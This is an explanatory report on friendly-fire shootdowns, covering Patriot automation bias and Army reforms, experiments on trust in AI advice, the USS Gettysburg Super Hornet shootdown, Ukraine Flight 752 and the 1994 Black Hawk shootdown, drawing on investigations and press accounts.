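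Hawley's team recommended that the Army re-examine its automation, operators' roles and command arrangements so that soldiers, not the system, made the final firing decisions. The team also recommended developing more expert crews and command teams.

The Army's own human factors specialists had been assessing Patriot for about 20 years when these findings emerged. Hawley reviewed their reports and concluded that they had concentrated on details such as controls, displays and symbols while the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often called them training issues to fix later, but rarely fixed them.

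### What the Defense Science Board added

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It judged the system's missile defence "a substantial success" but thought the way the Army operated Patriot was a poor match for the conflict. The protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software, which would suit heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board estimated that, across 41,000 sorties and up to 62 batteries, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill somebody.

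The board emphasised failures outside the control station more than Hawley did. It was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix Mode 4 IFF. Patriot, Aegis ships and early-warning aircraft also did not routinely combine their tracks into a shared picture. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its battalion. Better training would not have given its crew the missing information.

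The board wanted a reliable IFF system, better sharing of data, safe return routes for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley quotes its full, classified report as also recommending that crews train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". Such training would have directly addressed his complaint about rote drills.

### What the Army changed

The most direct change to Patriot's default was a software feature called Weapon Safe. After the war, some units still kept their launchers on standby, as crews had before the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that Weapon Safe blocked automatic engagements while the launchers stayed ready, so an operator had to consent explicitly to each engagement. This was much safer than standby, because readying a launcher no longer gave the system permission to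 fire.

In 2006 the Army also tested a new software version, PDB-6, together with a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. The centre resembled the operations room of an Aegis ship and would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. More people might catch more mistakes, but they would need to act quickly. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, far below the British estimate of about a minute.

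During the test of the PDB-6 software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test could not show how many of these problems the software caused, because the Army had not trained the crews properly for it. Even so, the human performance problems were mostly ignored in the request to release PDB-6 to units.

Hawley identified a bureaucratic reason why training lagged behind equipment. If a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored the plan. If a test exposed poor training, the evaluator could notify the responsible commands but could not require them to respond.

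His team then worked with the Army's air defence school on a demonstration of better training in which experts coached crews through deliberate practice. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also changed jobs too often to gain the several years of full-time experience that Hawley thought the work required. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, reported after a later test that Patriot needed a level of expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

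Hawley noted improvements by 2017. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to check the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Software tests still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

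More recent public evidence is much more about equipment than about crews. The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to migrate to the MEADS system by about 2015. The Army is instead connecting Patriot radars and launchers to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that also includes other radars. Soldiers in its operations centres monitor and direct engagements, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The network could reduce the isolation the board described, since a crew would no longer depend on one battery's radar.

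IBCS also had training problems early on. In a 2016 test, DOT&E could assess operators only on basic air defence missions, because the software was unstable and the operators had too little training on the new equipment. DOT&E looked again at training and at soldiers' ability to use the system during the main operational test, but put the details in a classified report in March 2023. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes another missile flight test, completed on 2 October 2025, as successful, but a successful interception is weak evidence about whether a crew would recognise a friendly aircraft that had been mislabelled.

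Patriot's tests have become more demanding. DOT&E describes putting operators into a simulated full-scale conflict with simultaneous missile, cyber and electronic attacks, which is much closer to what Hawley and the board wanted. But DOT&E's 2024 assessment, *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, found the radar meant to replace Patriot's existing one "not currently suitable", partly because of low reliability. The testers also lacked valid data on the new radar's effectiveness against ballistic missiles and its ability to survive anti-radiation missiles.

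### Do soldiers really trust machines too much?

Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing and training.

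The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used for the original experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The table covers the easier tasks, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
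| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all tasks with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all tasks with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the middle row adjust for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They were about as likely to be counted as rejecting good advice, but that row probably exaggerates distrust. If 236 cadets each did five easy tasks and received AI advice in four of nine conditions, they would have done about 524 tasks with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to count cadets who kept their first answer as rejecting advice even when the AI had agreed with them.

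Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters said the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they said testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made a negligible difference. This supports Hawley's emphasis on training and culture, because the Army told Patriot crews that their system was reliable and did not tell them about the misclassifications found in tests.

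However, Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The groups also differed in nationality and took the survey three years apart, so the result does not prove that military education caused the difference.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found that military personnel were reluctant to rely on an algorithm that recommends targets, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The study consisted of two Israeli experiments with 2,015 participants and used a replica of a real system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers.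 Giving participants more detail about the evidence removed the difference. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, participants identified people in images as enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. Participants often reversed their decisions when an AI agent disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. These participants were not soldiers, and the images left them uncertain, whereas the West Point cadets could check the easier pictures for themselves. People may defer to a machine most when they cannot check it independently, and Patriot crews often could not.

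The cadets and Holbrook's participants also made their own judgement before they heard the machine's, so they had an answer to defend, whereas a Patriot operator sees a track that the computer has already labelled. The cadets had no reason to fear for their lives, and the Israeli participants were deciding whether to attack, not whether to defend themselves. Although these results are good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines, they are weak evidence that a Patriot crew would not defer.

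None of these experiments tested the vigilance that worried Vane. Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission, here meaning acting on wrong advice, and acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission. Omissions are the greater danger in automatic mode, especially after hours without a problem. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software might therefore cause fewer false alarms but leave operators less prepared for the next one.

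How an organisation uses automation also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that even when the technology is similar, doctrine, training and certification can create automation bias, and that efforts to reduce the bias can work without preventing every accident.

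### Too little trust during a mass attack

A crew that has learned from 2003 to question every track could fail against a large missile attack. Hawley supports highly automated air defence when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed. Weapon Safe has the same drawback, since a person must approve every engagement. If a crew needed five seconds to approve each of 20 engagements, one after another, the last would wait 100 seconds, longer than the time available against a FROG-7.

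*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) offers some experimental support for Hawley's concern. Participants watched a simulated radar display and used a set of rules to decide which objects were threats. Following the rules perfectly would have caught 87 per cent of the threats and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of the harmless objects. Participants made more errors as the number of objects rose, though only 18 people provided usable data. A second experiment, with 14 people, compared ways of choosing which objects the computer should refer to a human. Referring only doubtful cases is more promising than asking an operator to check everything, provided the computer can identify those cases.

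Distrust of automation can also cause the kind of accident that human control is meant to prevent. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, whose crew, they write, rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. That overstates what Aegis had established, since it could not identify an aircraft's type. But the crew would have done better to trust its altitude data than the shouted reports that the plane was descending.

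The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then have to let the automation deal quickly with obvious ballistic missiles while questioning a doubtful label on a track that might be a returning aircraft. Hawley thinks people learn to tell these cases apart only through long practice with difficult ones, and in 2017 the Army was still moving operators to other jobs before they had enough of that practice.

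## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, December 2024

In late 2024 the Red Sea came close to the kind of war the Defense Science Board had predicted, with enemy missiles and friendly aircraft in the air together. Early on 22 December the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its crew of two ejected. The second narrowly missed the other jet, and everyone survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

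The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators found that the shootdown was entirely avoidable.

### A cruiser that had rarely sailed with its carrier

Gettysburg was responsible for defending Truman's strike group, the carrier and its escorts, against air attack. But the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships. One strike group official complained to investigators that there had been no time to discover what didn't work and try something else.

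Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week and Gettysburg since 18 December. On 21 December the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions, and nobody from Gettysburg had helped plan it. The carrier's air wing briefed its own air defence plan without full approval from the group's air and missile defence commander, and the brief did not reach every unit. Many of those on watch in Gettysburg's combat information center (operations room) did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. This weakened procedural identification, in which a crew recognises friendly aircraft by their planned routes and timing.

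### From the strike to the second missile

The table uses Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind Yemen, and draws mainly on the timeline in Marine Corps Times.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike on Houthi positions begins |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis attack with drones and missiles, and commanders divert some strike jets to defend the ships |
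| Before 23:25 | The jets head back to Truman; Gettysburg's operations room changes watch and its helicopter lands |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first Super Hornet |
| 92 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second |
| About 23:30 | Almost five minutes have passed without an order to stop from the strike group's battle watch captain |

The Houthi attack came sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised that strike jets had switched to air defence, and he called his superiors to voice concern. According to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before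 its release, reported some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

As the jets returned, the ship's information about the aircraft around it got worse. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while the helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the first shot. An E-2D Hawkeye early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers aboard Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, which gave them reason to treat anything still flying towards the ships as hostile. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew decided they were missiles.

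The first jet was serving as a tanker and had just refuelled the second. The tanker's crew saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another launch. Their pilot lit the afterburners and waited, ready to eject. The second missile's motor burned out and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, before exploding in the water.

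Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft. They stopped when somebody on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025).

### Why the jets appeared as unknown

IFF was the most direct way to recognise a friendly jet, but Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently in several ways. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members' reports of "stale" IFF data on their displays and of missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. A jet's transponder could therefore reply correctly without the operator seeing a current reply. A Navy official said the underlying software problem also affected other types of ship.

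Another fault affected the link between IFF and Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft so that a ship can follow an object its own radar detects poorly. Crew members told investigators that IFF was "not correlating with CEC", meaning the equipment did not reliably match IFF replies to the right shared tracks. A ship with this fault may receive a friendly aircraft's IFF reply and track the aircraft accurately, but still show the track as unknown.

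The Link 16 network offered a third means of identification, because each jet on it can automatically broadcast its position and identity in messages called PPLI (precise participant location and identification). The network had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. But it came back more than two hours before the first shot, so the outage alone cannot explain why the jets were unknown at 23:25. The investigators also listed a PPLI problem among the ship's defects, which suggests position reports could go missing even when the network was running.

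Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published in February 2025, ten months before the investigation. His sources each knew parts of the story. Eyer wrote that Gettysburg had received its Aegis software in a hurry, with serious faults that nobody disclosed to the crew. Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators sometimes got stuck in the computers. According to Eyer, an operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that Gettysburg later shot down. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it a missile.

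This sequence is plausible, and the official account of the radar supports part of it. If it is right, the ship identified the jet correctly, then lost the identification along with the track. Eyer is less convincing on CEC. He wrote that the system was not working that night and that the accident could not have happened if it had been. But the investigators heard that IFF replies did not always match CEC's tracks, so a working CEC might still have shown the jet as unknown.

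### What the watch team knew

Several crew members knew that IFF failed often, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators on duty at the time of the shootdown, who had just taken over the watch, did not know it had failed again. The investigators concluded that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working properly, even though Link 16 had been down for much of the evening. According to Eyer, the ship's crew knew that CEC was down but did not report it, though he does not say whether everyone on watch knew. They presumably knew about the reduced radar coverage, since the landing helicopter was their own. The published accounts do not establish whether they knew about the Hawkeye's radar.

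The crew did not know about the IFF fault, and this affected how they interpreted the missing reply on their screens. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when IFF works and almost no evidence when it is broken. A warning at the change of watch could have led the operators to look for other signs. According to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown them the aircraft were friendly. The Navy had also had a warning about IFF in 2003, when Mode 4 performed badly in Iraq.

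The investigators explicitly based their judgement partly on the condition of the ship's IFF and data links. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown could therefore mislead readers, though it may be true in a narrow sense if the main faults were in software.

### What the orders allowed, and who decided to fire

The published accounts of the investigation do not give the weapons control status. Eyer wrote that the group was at air defence warning red and that its ships were charged with killing anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is the definition of weapons free. If he is right, the ships were permitted to fire on the unknown jets even before anyone called them missiles. But a red warning does not by itself put ships at weapons free, and Eyer may have been describing how crews generally behave under attack rather than that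 night's order.

The status probably mattered less than the missile label. That label allowed the crew to fire in self-defence under any status, as it had allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado. A stricter status might have helped earlier, while the Super Hornets were still labelled unknown, by making the crew look for evidence that the aircraft were hostile.

The investigators treated the launches as decisions by Gettysburg's captain. The admiral commanding the strike group could overrule a decision to fire. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis was in automatic mode or launched by itself. Some of the wrong data came from machines, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which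 is automation bias.

According to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before every shot and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. This interlock was supposed to protect friendly aircraft, but if the jet's transponder fails or the ship's software loses the reply, the system allows the shot. Its rule for unknown targets is therefore the same as weapons free, whatever status the commander has declared.

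Designers had good reason to build it that way. An enemy missile never sends a reply, so a system that could not fire without one could not defend the ship. But they could have made the interlock distinguish between no reply and no working receiver. If the equipment had reported its own failure and required the captain to confirm the target by another means, the crew would at least have learned that their safeguard was missing. Confirmation would have taken a few seconds, which matters against a cruise missile. This design would also have required software that could detect the fault, which is hard when failures are intermittent.

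### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the display's marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread among the strike group's staff that the cruiser might be firing at friendly aircraft, a situation for which the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet".

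The battle watch captain, who monitors the fight on the admiral's behalf, was the officer best placed to act. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, that officer did not cancel it or order Gettysburg to break off, cease fire or hold fire. The War Zone also reports that calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard". Both accounts can be true if other people made the calls, or made them on circuits that the right person could not hear clearly.

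The investigators blamed the wider failure on ineffective communication and informality, and found confusion about what Gettysburg was shooting at. The Navy redacted many of their conclusions, and the published findings give no single reason for the battle watch captain's delay. One likely reason is that ordering the cruiser to stop firing also seemed dangerous. The group had been under attack for hours, and a mistaken order might have let a real missile through.

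The command arrangement, which Eyer describes as "command by negation", made hesitation easier. Under it, a subordinate, here the cruiser's captain, acts on his own judgement unless the admiral or the battle watch captain cancels the action. This is much faster than asking permission for each shot, but silence from above counts as consent, just as an operator's silence does when a weapon is in automatic mode. A confused battle watch captain who said nothing was in effect letting the cruiser continue.

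The five-minute delay did not cause the first shootdown, because the missile was already in the air when the alarm began. To prevent the second launch, somebody would have had to understand the mistake and get an order to Gettysburg within 92 seconds, which would have been difficult but possible. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet. Even after the second launch, a "hold fire" order might have led the crew to try to destroy the missile in flight. The shout of "abort" aboard Gettysburg, rather than anyone on the carrier, probably saved the third aircraft.

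A strike group could reverse the default once somebody reports friendly fire, so that any "Bittersweet" call stops all further shots at unknown tracks until the battle watch captain clears them. Crews might abuse the rule or make the call by mistake, and a long pause would endanger ships under missile attack. The rule would still have suited this case, in which several people suspected friendly fire and the officer with the power to act did nothing for almost five minutes.

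### The verdict on the captain and everyone else

The investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, including what his team had but did not pass on to him. He had "low situational awareness", and the team in the operations room could not help him regain awareness. The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. But they thought he had been able to understand and reduce the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch teams.

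This standard is harsh for a decision made in seconds, and hindsight makes the jets look more obviously friendly than they did that night. It is fairer when applied to the preceding days. Before a strike, a captain can ask when the aircraft will return, and can insist that each new watch knows which systems are broken.

The investigators criticised people throughout the strike group as well as the captain. These people "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but failed to provide "forceful backup", which in the Navy means speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, and persisting until that person responds. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the main causes, along with too little joint training and a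 lack of cohesion across the group.

Eyer's article gives two possible examples of this. An operator aboard Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computers. Somebody on the carrier said on the air defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not persistently enough for anyone to take notice. Fatigue may have made people less likely to speak up or listen. WHRO reports that some of those on watch aboard the cruiser had been on duty for more than nine hours.

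Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he himself, as fleet commander, had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. His admission makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one captain's mistake.

Hodges gave up command on 30 January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reported the Navy's statement that he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances, and The Washington Times describes a standard two-year tour. Some accounts say he "was relieved", but in the Navy that can mean only that a successor took over. Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" over the shootdown but refused to say against whom. Investigators found that accounts of the night had leaked onto social media partly because the aviators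 had grown frustrated and thought nobody was being held accountable or fixing the problem.

### Old faults and new ones

Much of what went wrong aboard Gettysburg resembled the failures described in the investigation into USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655. In both cases the crew had recently been in combat and expected another attack. Each captain relied on other people's reading of the screens, and contradictory information did not change his mind. Both crews also had trouble matching IFF data to the right aircraft. In 1988 the crew attributed a military reply to the airliner that was not its own, while in 2024 the jets' identification did not reach their tracks.

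The Gettysburg case differed from Vincennes in the condition of the equipment. Vincennes's crew would have done better to trust the altitude data from Aegis, whereas Gettysburg's crew trusted systems that gave them incomplete information. Gettysburg was also the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation, including major upgrades to its air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Its crew had more sources of identification than Vincennes's, but several depended on software and networks that could fail without an obvious warning.

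The failure to stop after firing at one aircraft was also new. Gettysburg's crew fired at one friendly aircraft, then another, and began to engage a third, whereas Vincennes fired both of its missiles at the same airliner.

The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF software problem, which it found across the fleet. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong. The software repairs should make friendly jets appear as unknown less often. If IFF fails for some other reason, the people on watch will still need to find out that it has failed, and the group's exercises will need to have given them practice at identifying aircraft without it.

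## Ukraine International Flight 752, the 1994 Black Hawks and the 2026 Gulf shootdowns

Wrongful shootdowns can result from human error as well as from automation like Patriot's automatic mode or faulty software like Gettysburg's. An Iranian missile operator in 2020 and two American fighter pilots in 1994 misidentified their targets themselves and fired manually, killing 202 people in total. The operator did not have permission to fire, and the pilots had flown past their targets to look at them.

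### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

Early on 8 January 2020, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's main international airport. Within minutes, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at the plane and it crashed, killing all 176 people aboard.

About four hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence forces were expecting a counter-attack. The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. It belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's system of government.

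After three days of denials, Iran admitted that its forces had shot down the airliner. The fullest Iranian account is *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AAIB). The local times in the table come from that report, except for a few from a later Canadian report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor arrives at its position west of Tehran |
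| 02:00 | Iran launches missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| 04:54 | The crew move the Tor about 100 metres and fail to realign it with north |
| About 05:55 | The military clears Flight 752 to start its engines |
| 06:07 | The Tor goes from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off, almost an hour late |
| About 06:14 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
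| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:57 | The first missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | The crew fire the second missile |
| 06:18 | The airliner crashes |

The alignment error made a departing airliner look like an incoming attack. A Tor's display shows directions relative to north, so the system has to know where north is. According to Iran's AAIB, this one was wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying north-west. The operator saw a target on a bearing of 250 degrees, flying north-east, as if it were approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq. (These bearings imply an error of 107 degrees, the figure Iran gave in 2020, but two degrees make no practical difference.)

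Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said that the operator took the target for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide. In the investigators' timeline, 20 seconds passed between the unanswered message and the launch, and the operator had been watching the target for some time before that.

The wrong bearing does not fully explain the mistake, because it did not affect the target's speed or height. When the first missile exploded, the airliner was climbing through about 7,900 feet at 250 knots. A typical cruise missile flies much lower and nearly twice as fast.

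### What Canada's investigators accepted and disputed

Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents on the flight. Its government formed a forensic team of officials with access to classified intelligence but not to the launcher, its recorders or its crew. Their report, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), accepts much of Iran's account of the operator's actions. The team thought the operator had probably misaligned the system and mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. They found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. Because the two governments had opposite interests, their agreement on these points is fairly strong evidence that they are true.

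The team mainly objected that Iran blamed the operator for failures much higher in the chain of command. Nine airliners had left the airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them after the Tor moved at 04:54. On a misaligned display, those four should also have appeared to come from Iraq. The team concluded that the operator had very likely checked earlier flights with the command post in charge of the launcher, and that the command post had therefore missed several chances to notice the error.

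According to Iran, the Tor was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would rule out those missed chances. The Canadians doubted that a unit on high alert would have been on standby, and they were probably right. Hajizadeh himself said that units were at their highest level of alert and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". But the Canadians inferred the earlier conversations from Iran's stated procedures and cited no record of one.

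If the Canadian version is correct, an answer from the command post may have stopped the operator from firing at four other airliners. If so, the requirement to ask permission worked until the link failed.

The account of the failed message is also uncertain. Iran's investigators said the coordination centre's recordings did not contain the message, and the Canadians could not confirm that the operator had tried to send it. They found no evidence of jamming and thought any failure probably came from an overloaded network or command post. They also noted that a general outage should have affected other launchers, but Iran had not reported this.

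The Tor had other ways to distinguish an airliner from a missile, but it is unclear which worked. The airliner's transponder was functioning, though Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders. Some Tors have a camera that might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights. The Canadians heard that the operator might have been an instructor on the system, which would make inexperience a less likely explanation.

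Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the forensic team, reached a similar conclusion. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called the Iranian account plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They objected that the report "says what happened, but doesn't address the why". Iran's investigators considered military activities outside their remit, so they did not examine the operator's training or supervision.

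The forensic team also judged the decision to keep Tehran's airspace open flawed, while Fox and Van Themsche said only that Iran's report had not fully explained it. Iran had rated the risk of misidentifying a flight leaving a civil airport as low. Its only precaution was to require military clearance before such flights started their engines. Flight 752 had this clearance, but nobody has shown that the information reached the launcher. Iran knew the danger from experience, since an American cruiser had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

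### When the link failed, so did the rule

Iran's procedures covered this situation. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's earlier report, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), states that operators who cannot reach the coordination centre and receive no fire command "are not authorized to fire". Janes, the defence publisher, describes this as a standing order to hold fire. The published wording contains no exception for self-defence, so the rule may have been stricter than American weapons hold, which has one.

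Under the rule, an operator who got no answer was not to fire. But this was only an instruction, and the launcher could fire without any signal from the centre. For the rule to work, an operator who believed that a cruise missile was coming, and who could not reach anyone, had to let it pass.

The officers of Echo, the Patriot battery that lost contact with its command post in April 2003, reportedly did the reverse, holding fire because they distrusted their display even though they still had authority to shoot. In both cases, the crew's beliefs about the target influenced them more than their orders about lost contact did.

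A rule like Iran's is also most likely to fail during a high alert, when it matters most. If the Canadians are right about overload, the alert that frightened the operator also filled the network with messages. The people who wrote the rule may have thought of a communications failure as an isolated fault, but an expected attack makes both a communications failure and a mistaken shot more likely.

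Designers could enforce the rule by building a launcher that cannot fire without an electronic release from the centre. Such a lock would have stopped this launch, but an enemy could disarm the launcher by jamming the link. Iran expected an attack that night, so its commanders might reasonably have refused to accept that risk. US policy on autonomous weapons has its own requirements for systems that lose contact with their operators.

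Sending civil flight data to the launcher, with a backup link, would have cost much less. The Canadians' military advisers said that some countries with older systems mark airliners' routes on the radar display by hand. This works without a data link during the engagement, but it would not have helped on this Tor unless someone had noticed the alignment error. With the display wrong by 105 degrees, the airliner would still have appeared outside the marked routes.

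The operator's last chance to prevent the crash came after the launch. The first missile took 18 seconds to reach the airliner, and the missile experts the Canadians consulted thought an operator could probably stop a missile in flight by ending its radar guidance. Instead, when the crew saw that the target was still flying, they fired again.

### Two pilots who looked at their targets

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and a French officer. The helicopters were carrying officials of an operation that protected Iraq's Kurds, and the fighters were enforcing that operation's no-fly zone.

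The F-15 pilots had far more time than a missile crew, with about eight minutes between their first radar contact and the shots. The helicopters were flying slowly through valleys and threatening no one, so the pilots could have flown past again for another look.

Electronic identification had already failed. The helicopters were transmitting a Mode 1 code meant for use outside the no-fly zone, because nobody had told their crews to change it on entering. The lead fighter pilot tried the encrypted Mode 4 and briefly received a friendly reply, but got no reply on later attempts. The Air Force's investigators could not establish why. The operation's rules required the fighters to be the first aircraft in the zone that morning, so their pilots had little reason to expect friendly helicopters there.

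Visual identification was meant to catch such errors. The lead pilot flew past once, fast and several hundred feet above the helicopters, and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The external fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' stub wings made them look more like Hinds from above. The pilots did not see the American flags painted on the helicopters, and neither had much training in recognising helicopters.

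The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds, although the wingman had not positively identified them. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter.

Controllers in an AWACS, an American radar aircraft, had better information than the fighter pilots. One of them had spoken to the helicopters' crews and labelled the helicopters as friendly. But the helicopters had stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, so they and the fighters could not hear each other. When the helicopters disappeared from radar among the mountains, the controllers did not keep a reliable record of the helicopters' location.

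The lead pilot reported his radar contacts to the AWACS twice. A controller first answered that nothing was there, and later confirmed radar returns. Nobody told the pilot that friendly helicopters were operating in the zone. When he reported two Hinds and said he was engaging, a controller acknowledged the message. The attack went ahead without objection from people who could have stopped it, as happened with Gettysburg 30 years later.

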